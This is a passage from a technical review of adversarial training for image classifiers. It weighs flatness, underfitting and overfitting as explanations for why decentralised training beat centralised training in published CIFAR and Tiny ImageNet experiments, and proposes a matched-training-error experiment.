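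An attacker makes that point unstable. Even if $x$ is zero, a perturbation of size $c$ produces an error of $cy$, so gradient descent keeps shrinking $y$ until it reaches zero. The final sharpness is at most on the order of $\eta + c^2$, which is 0.015 for $\eta = 0.005$ and $c = 0.1$, compared with about 400 without an attacker. Sharp minima still exist, because the sharpness at a point with $y = 0$ is $(|x|+c)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large. Gradient descent doesn't end up at them because it also brings $x$ close to zero.

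The model is flat for a reason that may not carry over to image classification. It represents a predictor $y(x+z)$ for an input $z$, with a single training input and a target of zero. Setting $y$ to zero makes the predictor ignore its input, which is the right solution to this problem. A classifier that ignored its input would also be flat and robust to attack, but it would be useless because it would give every image the same label.

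### Reconciling the two results

The two papers study different things under the name of sharpness.

| | Yamada and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Solutions for different attack strengths | Changes during a run, with and without an attack |
| Theory | Logistic regression at an exact minimum | Gradient descent on two weights |
| Network experiments | 18-layer residual network | Four types of small network, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in the main runs |
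| Loss in the network experiments | Classification with softmax outputs | Mean squared error |
| Effect of weight changes on the attack | Included | Left out of the network measurements |

The two patterns are compatible because a network can become flatter late in training and still end up sharper than one trained against a weaker attack. Feng and Paudice also used fairly weak attacks on CIFAR-10, with $\ell_\infty$ bounds of 2/255 to 4/255, to study the dynamics rather than maximise robustness. Their results may not hold at the usual 8/255.

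The last row of the table matters most because all of the sharpening in the logistic-regression theorem comes from the attack changing as the weights change. At the theorem's minimum, the attacker has reduced every input to zero, so the loss on these fixed examples doesn't depend on the weights. The fixed-example measure that Feng and Paudice use would therefore give a sharpness of zero there, while the curvature in the theorem is $\epsilon/(2\|w\|)$.

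Liu and colleagues saw a similar response in deep networks when they moved the weights along the direction of greatest curvature. The decline that Feng and Paudice observed might therefore shrink or disappear if they reran the attack after each change to the weights.

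## Centralised and decentralised adversarial training compared

Cao and colleagues found that, at the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255, decentralised training could end in a sharper region than centralised training and still produce a more robust model. They attribute this to centralised training having fitted the perturbed training images less well. This explanation applies the optimisation view to a real comparison of methods, and the published accuracies allow a partial check of it.

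### The set-up

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet-200, with wide residual networks of 28 layers (34 for CIFAR-100). Most runs had 16 workers connected at random. Others arranged 16 workers in a grid, or 8, 16 or 32 in a ring. Each worker used batches of 128 or 256, and the centralised model used a batch as large as all the workers' batches combined.

The main runs used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without momentum. The learning rate started at 0.1 for all three methods and dropped three times over 350 to 500 epochs. Cao and colleagues measured the models' robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Because they simulated the workers mainly on a single GPU, the experiments do not show which method would be faster on real distributed hardware.

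### Accuracy with plain SGD

The first table gives the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 for 16 randomly connected workers with 128 images each.

| Method | Unaltered images, best | AutoAttack, best | Unaltered images, final | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 71.11% | 35.89% | 71.44% | 35.86% |
| Consensus | 80.95% | 45.16% | 82.74% | 43.05% |
| Diffusion | 84.02% | 44.46% | 84.38% | 38.71% |

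Both decentralised methods beat centralised training by about nine points at the best checkpoint. By the end of training, consensus was still 7.2 points ahead, but diffusion only 2.9.

Centralised and decentralised training ranked the same way in the other settings. Each cell below gives the best model's accuracy under AutoAttack, then the final model's.

| Data and perturbation bound | Centralised | Consensus | Diffusion |
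|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 3/255 | 60.97%; 59.55% | 71.90%; 69.18% | 70.70%; 68.52% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 54.03%; 52.26% | 64.27%; 60.76% | 63.27%; 60.02% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 16.28%; 15.47% | 23.70%; 21.52% | 20.92%; 18.86% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 3/255 | 29.07%; 28.27% | 42.72%; 39.01% | 40.33%; 39.39% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.49%; 25.20% | 38.09%; 34.33% | 34.60%; 33.50% |
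| Tiny ImageNet-200, $\ell_\infty$, 3/255 | 22.22%; 19.67% | 32.54%; 27.75% | 27.11%; 25.50% |
| Tiny ImageNet-200, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 24.41%; 22.44% | 37.60%; 31.67% | 31.73%; 30.87% |

These differences are too large to be chance variation between runs. An earlier version of the paper gave averages over three runs with different random seeds, and its figures for the same CIFAR settings differ from the revised ones by less than two points. But neither set of figures includes standard deviations, so small differences between consensus and diffusion may not be reliable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for example, the best consensus model beat the best diffusion model on the random graph, but the best diffusion model was ahead on the ring (44.84% against 44.36%).

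All of these CIFAR-10 models are less robust than models trained centrally with small batches. The earlier version of the paper gives a typical robust accuracy of around 51% without extra data, for perturbations of up to 8/255. So the experiments show that decentralised training works better than centralised training when the total batch is large, but not that it works better in general.

### How Cao and colleagues explain the differences

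Under the two milder attacks, 3/255 and the $\ell_2$ bound, the decentralised models were both flatter and more robust. The flatness view predicts this combination, as does the escaping-efficiency theorem, under which decentralised methods leave the neighbourhood of a minimum faster when ε is small.

Cao and colleagues also ran a more direct test under these milder attacks, starting decentralised training from a model that centralised training had already produced. This is closer to the theorem's assumption that training begins near a minimum. The decentralised methods again ended in flatter regions, which makes it less likely that they only looked flatter because they had started somewhere else. However, a fair comparison would also need to give the centralised model the same amount of extra training.

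The pattern did not hold at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was noticeably sharper than the centralised one, yet it was more robust. Cao and colleagues concluded that flatness matters but can't be the only factor, then looked at training error. Centralised training had visibly higher training error, especially at 8/255, which they think helps explain why it produced the least robust model.

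Among the decentralised methods, diffusion reached a lower training error than consensus. According to the paper, consensus could still be more robust because it generally found flatter regions of the loss landscape.

The paper uses training error to explain why diffusion beats centralised training, and flatness to explain why consensus beats diffusion. Both explanations could be true, but someone free to use either factor could explain almost any ranking of three models. The account needs an estimate of how much each factor contributes, and the paper shows training errors only as curves.

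A simpler explanation is that the centralised model might look flat at 8/255 because it fits the attacked training images poorly, as its high training error shows. In the comparison by Stutz and colleagues, the flat models were mostly the ones that fitted these images badly. If poor fit itself makes a model flat, then comparing the centralised model's sharpness with that of a much better fitted model is weak evidence about the benefits of flat minima.

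### What the accuracies imply about the gaps

Some of the missing information follows from the fact that robust test error equals training error plus the gap. In the first table, the final test errors under AutoAttack are 64.1% for centralised training, 57.0% for consensus and 61.3% for diffusion.

Diffusion had a lower training error than consensus but a test error 4.3 points higher. If both errors were measured under the same attack, diffusion's generalisation gap was more than 4.3 points wider. So the method with the lower training error did not produce the more robust final model.

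Lower training error may explain why diffusion produced a more robust model than centralised training. Diffusion's test error was 2.9 points lower, and its training error was lower too. But suppose its training error was 20 points lower. The gap between its training and test error would then be 17.1 points wider than centralised training's, and only 2.9 of those 20 points would have carried over to the test set.

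The three methods therefore resemble the invented models A, B and C in this report's first table. Centralised training fits worst and diffusion fits best, while consensus falls in between and is the most robust.

Early stopping shrinks consensus's lead over diffusion on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the lead was 4.3 points at the end of training but only 0.7 at the best checkpoint, so most of the final lead came from consensus losing less accuracy late in training. The other datasets don't follow this pattern. On Tiny ImageNet-200 with the $\ell_2$ attack, consensus led by 5.9 points at the best checkpoint and 0.8 at the end. Reduced overfitting therefore doesn't fully explain consensus's advantage, and its extra flatness could still be a reason for its lead at the best checkpoint.

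### Did centralised training underfit?

The centralised model's robust accuracy fell only from 35.89% at its best checkpoint to 35.86% at its final one. This stability suggests underfitting, because a model that has not yet fitted its training images has little opportunity to overfit them. Its accuracy on unaltered test images, which was 11 to 13 points below that of the decentralised models, also suggests underfitting.

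The ring experiments complicate the diagnosis. Each worker again used batches of 128, so the centralised model's total batch size was 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096. Each cell gives the best model's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, followed by the final model's.

| Workers on the ring | Centralised | Consensus | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.32%; 33.84% | 44.99%; 38.64% | 39.96%; 37.38% |
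| 16 | 35.89%; 35.86% | 44.36%; 43.49% | 44.84%; 39.85% |
| 32 | 34.09%; 34.13% | 43.02%; 43.05% | 43.37%; 39.62% |

With 8 workers instead of 16, the centralised model took about twice as many steps, and its final accuracy on unaltered images rose from 71.4% to 78.7%. Its robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint but then fell by 3.5 points, leaving the final model less robust than the one trained with 16 workers. This suggests that underfitting was not the only problem.

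Yet Cao and colleagues describe centralised training error at 8/255 as particularly high on the ring too, whatever the number of workers. A model can apparently start to overfit while it still fits its training images poorly. A late fall in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out underfitting, although the absence of one is consistent with it.

Decentralised training's advantage in robustness, measured in percentage points, was smaller at 8/255 than at 3/255, although the difference in training error was most obvious at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, consensus's final lead was 9.6 points at 3/255 and 7.2 at 8/255, and diffusion's was 9.0 and 2.9. CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. If poor optimisation were the main reason for centralised training's low robustness, one might expect the advantage to be largest at 8/255.

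Cao and colleagues can account for this, since their decentralised models had an advantage in both flatness and optimisation under the milder attack. Overfitting could also account for part of it, because diffusion lost 5.8 points after its best checkpoint at 8/255 but only 2.2 at 3/255. The comparison also depends on whether the advantage is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Consensus's final accuracy was 1.20 times that of centralised training at 8/255 and 1.16 times at 3/255, so its relative advantage was larger at 8/255, the reverse of the order in percentage points.

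### Equal steps, unequal training error

The obvious explanation for centralised training's high training error is too few steps. At 24 updates per epoch, a 350-epoch run has only about 8,400 updates. Reducing the total batch size from 2,048 to 128 would give 16 times as many.

But decentralised training took the same number of steps, since each worker went through only its own share of the images, 128 at a time. Averaging between neighbours doesn't move the overall average of the workers' models, because the weights each worker gives and receives both add up to 1. In both consensus and diffusion, this average $\bar w$ therefore follows

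$$\bar w \leftarrow \bar w - \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(w_k),$$

which is the centralised update except that each gradient comes from a worker's own model $w_k$ instead of the shared one. In the earlier example of two workers with weights 1 and 3, the average moved from 2 to 1.8 under both methods. A centralised model starting from 2 would also have moved to 1.8.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, the average of the 16 models would follow the same path as the centralised model, given the same batches. So a shortage of steps alone can't explain why one method fits so much better than the other. Either taking the gradients at 16 different models speeds up the fitting, or the two training runs differ in some other way.

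The implicit penalty on sharpness is one possible explanation for diffusion's better fit, because a fixed learning rate often works better in a flatter region. This explanation is less convincing at 8/255, where diffusion fitted better but ended in a sharper region, although the penalty could have helped earlier in training.

Batch normalisation also differs between centralised and decentralised training. Wide residual networks normally use the mean and variance of the current batch to rescale their internal signals. In a centralised run on one GPU, these statistics come from as many as 2,048 images, while each decentralised worker uses its own 128. The noisier statistics from smaller batches could change both how easily a network fits and how much it overfits. Cao and colleagues treat centralised training on one machine and on several synchronised workers as mathematically equivalent, but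 with batch normalisation that holds only if the workers also share their batch statistics. A centralised run that computed the statistics separately for each group of 128 images would show how much this difference matters.

The escaping-efficiency theorem can't explain the high training error, since it predicts that centralised training stays closest to the bottom of a valley.

### Training with momentum

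Momentum provides the best available test of whether centralised training had optimised poorly. With a coefficient of 0.9, each step adds nine tenths of the previous step to the new one. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow towards

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$$

times their original length. A learning rate of 0.1 without momentum is thus roughly comparable to 0.01 with it, a slow pace for a run with only 8,400 updates.

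Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison with momentum and otherwise similar settings. The table gives the final models' accuracy under AutoAttack, again for 16 workers with batches of 128.

| Data and perturbation bound | Centralised, plain | Centralised, momentum | Consensus, plain | Consensus, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 35.86% | 38.86% | 43.05% | 40.18% |
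| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 3/255 | 59.55% | 70.54% | 69.18% | 72.00% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 52.26% | 61.96% | 60.76% | 63.21% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 15.47% | 17.72% | 21.52% | 19.39% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 3/255 | 28.27% | 37.95% | 39.01% | 40.89% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.20% | 33.67% | 34.33% | 35.67% |

The advantage of consensus over centralised training shrank from 6–11 points to 1–3. For the two milder attacks, nearly all of the reduction came from centralised training improving. Momentum alone closed at least 90% of the gap between the centralised model and plain consensus on CIFAR-100, and raised the centralised model above plain consensus on CIFAR-10.

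At 8/255, momentum closed only about 40% of the distance. The rest of the narrowing came from consensus getting worse, by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. Momentum is meant to make consensus fit faster. If it did, the faster fit reduced robustness here, as the overfitting view would predict.

Improving the optimiser removed most of the advantage at 3/255 but less than half of it at 8/255, even though the training curves make poor optimisation look most important at 8/255.

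Diffusion is the exception, and Cao and colleagues need the optimisation explanation most for this method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the final centralised model with momentum scored 83.88% on unaltered images and 38.86% under AutoAttack, while plain diffusion scored 84.38% and 38.71%. Diffusion's final robustness advantage over centralised training at this bound therefore disappears when centralised training uses momentum.

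The robustness gap remains at the best checkpoints, where plain diffusion reached 44.46% robust accuracy and centralised training with momentum reached only 39.34%. The more powerful optimiser therefore did not give the centralised model the robustness that diffusion achieved midway through training.

Momentum doesn't test optimisation alone, either, because it lengthens the steps and so also increases the effect of batch noise by roughly the same factor of ten. This noise may push the weights out of sharp minima. The centralised models may therefore have become more robust because they fitted better, because they ended in flatter regions, or both. The momentum results include only accuracies, not the training errors or loss plots that might distinguish these explanations.

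### A small advantage remains

With momentum, consensus still ended ahead of centralised training in all 14 combinations of dataset, attack and batch size. Most leads were small, and several were no larger than the differences between the two published versions of the plain-SGD results. But chance would rarely put the same method ahead every time, so consensus probably has a real advantage that momentum doesn't remove.

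Diffusion was also usually ahead of centralised training. One exception was CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with batches of 256 per worker, where its best model scored 38.20% and the centralised one 38.70%.

The TRADES results are similar. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with batches of 128, the best models scored 43.47% with centralised training, 45.54% with consensus and 45.39% with diffusion. By the end of training, these scores had fallen to 40.10%, 41.20% and 41.46%. So centralised training overfitted by more than three points and scored about one to two points below the decentralised methods.

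The ranking reversed in one TRADES setting, CIFAR-100 at 8/255 with batches of 256. The final centralised model scored 18.87%, ahead of diffusion at 18.33% and consensus at 18.10%. The differences are too small to show that centralised training is better in this setting, but they show that the advantage of decentralised training depends on the training recipe.

Because TRADES adds a penalty to the loss, its results are weaker evidence than the momentum runs of how well each method minimises the plain adversarial risk. With TRADES, a centralised model can reach 43.47% at 8/255 with the same total batch, 7.6 points more than with plain PGD training. In large-batch training, changing the objective would therefore help nearly as much as switching to a decentralised scheme.

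### Large batches need a different learning rate

The centralised runs used the same initial learning rate at every batch size. In ordinary training, a common rule is to raise the rate in proportion to the batch size, since a larger batch gives a more accurate gradient and fewer steps per epoch. Under this rule, going from 128 to 2,048 images would raise the rate from 0.1 to 1.6. That might be too high for adversarial training, because its gradients change abruptly, but the best rate for such a large batch could easily be above 0.1.

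Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, studied the same problem in centralised training. They used standard adversarial training on ImageNet with a 50-layer residual network. As they increased the batch size with the number of machines, accuracy fell a lot on both attacked and unaltered images. With $M$ machines and a fixed number of epochs, the model gets one update for every $M$ it would get on a single machine.

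Their remedy is to set the step length separately for each layer. If $w_i$ are the weights of layer $i$ and $u_i$ is the direction that the optimiser proposes, the update is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \mu\,\min(\|w_i\|,\,10)\,\frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|}.$$

Dividing by the length of $u_i$ makes the size of a layer's step independent of the size of its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.01, a layer of length 5 moves by 0.05 whether its gradient is tiny or huge, and no layer moves by more than 0.1. Layers with small gradients therefore keep learning, and a layer with large gradients can't disrupt the step for the others.

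Zhang and colleagues report that their full method matched or exceeded the best robust accuracies of the time and sped up training. They attribute the layer-wise rule's success to a smoother path that permits a larger learning rate without leading to sharp minima. So their explanation, like that of Cao and colleagues, involves both optimisation and flatness.

Still, the result shows that a shared model and a large batch don't have to produce a badly fitted network. Cao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that large batches matter in practice, but their centralised baseline uses ordinary SGD, with or without momentum. A layer-wise learning rate would have made this baseline stronger.

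Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023) had earlier introduced the adversarial versions of consensus and diffusion in *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*. They allowed different workers to face attacks of different strengths, or attacks measured in different norms. They reported that, on non-convex problems, decentralised training could be more robust than both workers training alone and centralised training, and they attributed this to the network of connections between the workers.

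For non-convex losses, the convergence guarantees in that study show that the decentralised methods reach an approximately stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is close to zero. The loss itself can still be high there, so the guarantees don't imply that decentralised training fits the data better, and they don't explain its advantage. The later study also measures flatness and training error, which are both possible causes of the advantage.

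### Averaging as a hidden ingredient

Every round of communication averages models, and averaging weights can improve robustness by itself. A running average added 6.2 points to PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which is close to the 7.2 points by which plain consensus finally beat plain centralised training.

A running average combines one model's weights from many points in time, and it usually doesn't affect later training steps. Decentralised training combines the current weights of several models, and the next step starts from the result. Both kinds of averaging reduce the noise in the weights and could produce a model in a flatter part of a loss valley than the models they combine.

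A centralised run with a running average would therefore be a useful control. If it matched consensus, the benefit would come from averaging, and separate workers with separate data would be unnecessary. Decentralised training also ends with 16 models, whose average may be more robust than a typical worker's model, so the comparison should include both.

### An experiment with matched training errors

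Comparing models that fit the perturbed training images equally well is the direct way to separate optimisation from the other explanations. Training error already varies over the course of each method's training, so one could save checkpoints throughout, attack them all in the same way, and plot robust test error against robust training error.

Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that the centralised model ends with a training error of 60% and a test error of 64%. The diffusion model passes 60% training error early in its run. If its test error at that point is also about 64%, its later advantage over centralised training comes from fitting the training images more closely. If its test error is 58%, six points of the advantage have some other source, and one can check whether the diffusion model was flatter than the centralised model at the same training error.

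The optimisation view predicts that the curves for the three methods will lie close together, at least while training error is high. The flatness view predicts that the flatter method will have the lower curve. The overfitting view predicts that the curves may coincide at first but will separate as training error falls, with test error rising sooner for some methods than for others.

Two models with the same training error may be at different stages of training. Diffusion might reach 60% error while its learning rate is 0.1, whereas the centralised model reaches it only after the rate has dropped to 0.001. Since a drop in the learning rate changes robustness quickly, the diffusion model could look less robust for that reason alone. Lowering the diffusion run's learning rate as soon as it approaches the target error would let both models finish at the same rate.

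Training error should also be matched by tuning centralised training until it fits as well as the decentralised methods do, not only by stopping the better-fitted method early. This would take a separate search over centralised training's learning rate, momentum, a layer-wise rate and, if necessary, more epochs. The decentralised methods would need an equally thorough search, because otherwise the comparison would favour centralised training.

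Training error needs the same care as the losses in the earlier comparison protocol. Each worker's model should be evaluated on all the training images, because its error could be lower on its own 3,000 images than on the other workers' images. If the decentralised curve showed each worker's error on its own share and the centralised curve showed the shared model's error on all the images, decentralised training could appear to fit better than it does.

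Measuring what is left of the advantage would require several seeds. If repeated runs of each method vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a lead of 1.3 points is inconclusive. With five runs of each method, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, and the same lead would be fairly convincing.

The first half of this experiment would add little work to the existing study, since it only requires evaluating more checkpoints from the same runs. Cao and colleagues already have training curves for all three methods. Measuring robust test accuracy at a few more points along those curves would show whether diffusion and centralised training differ in anything other than how far training progressed.
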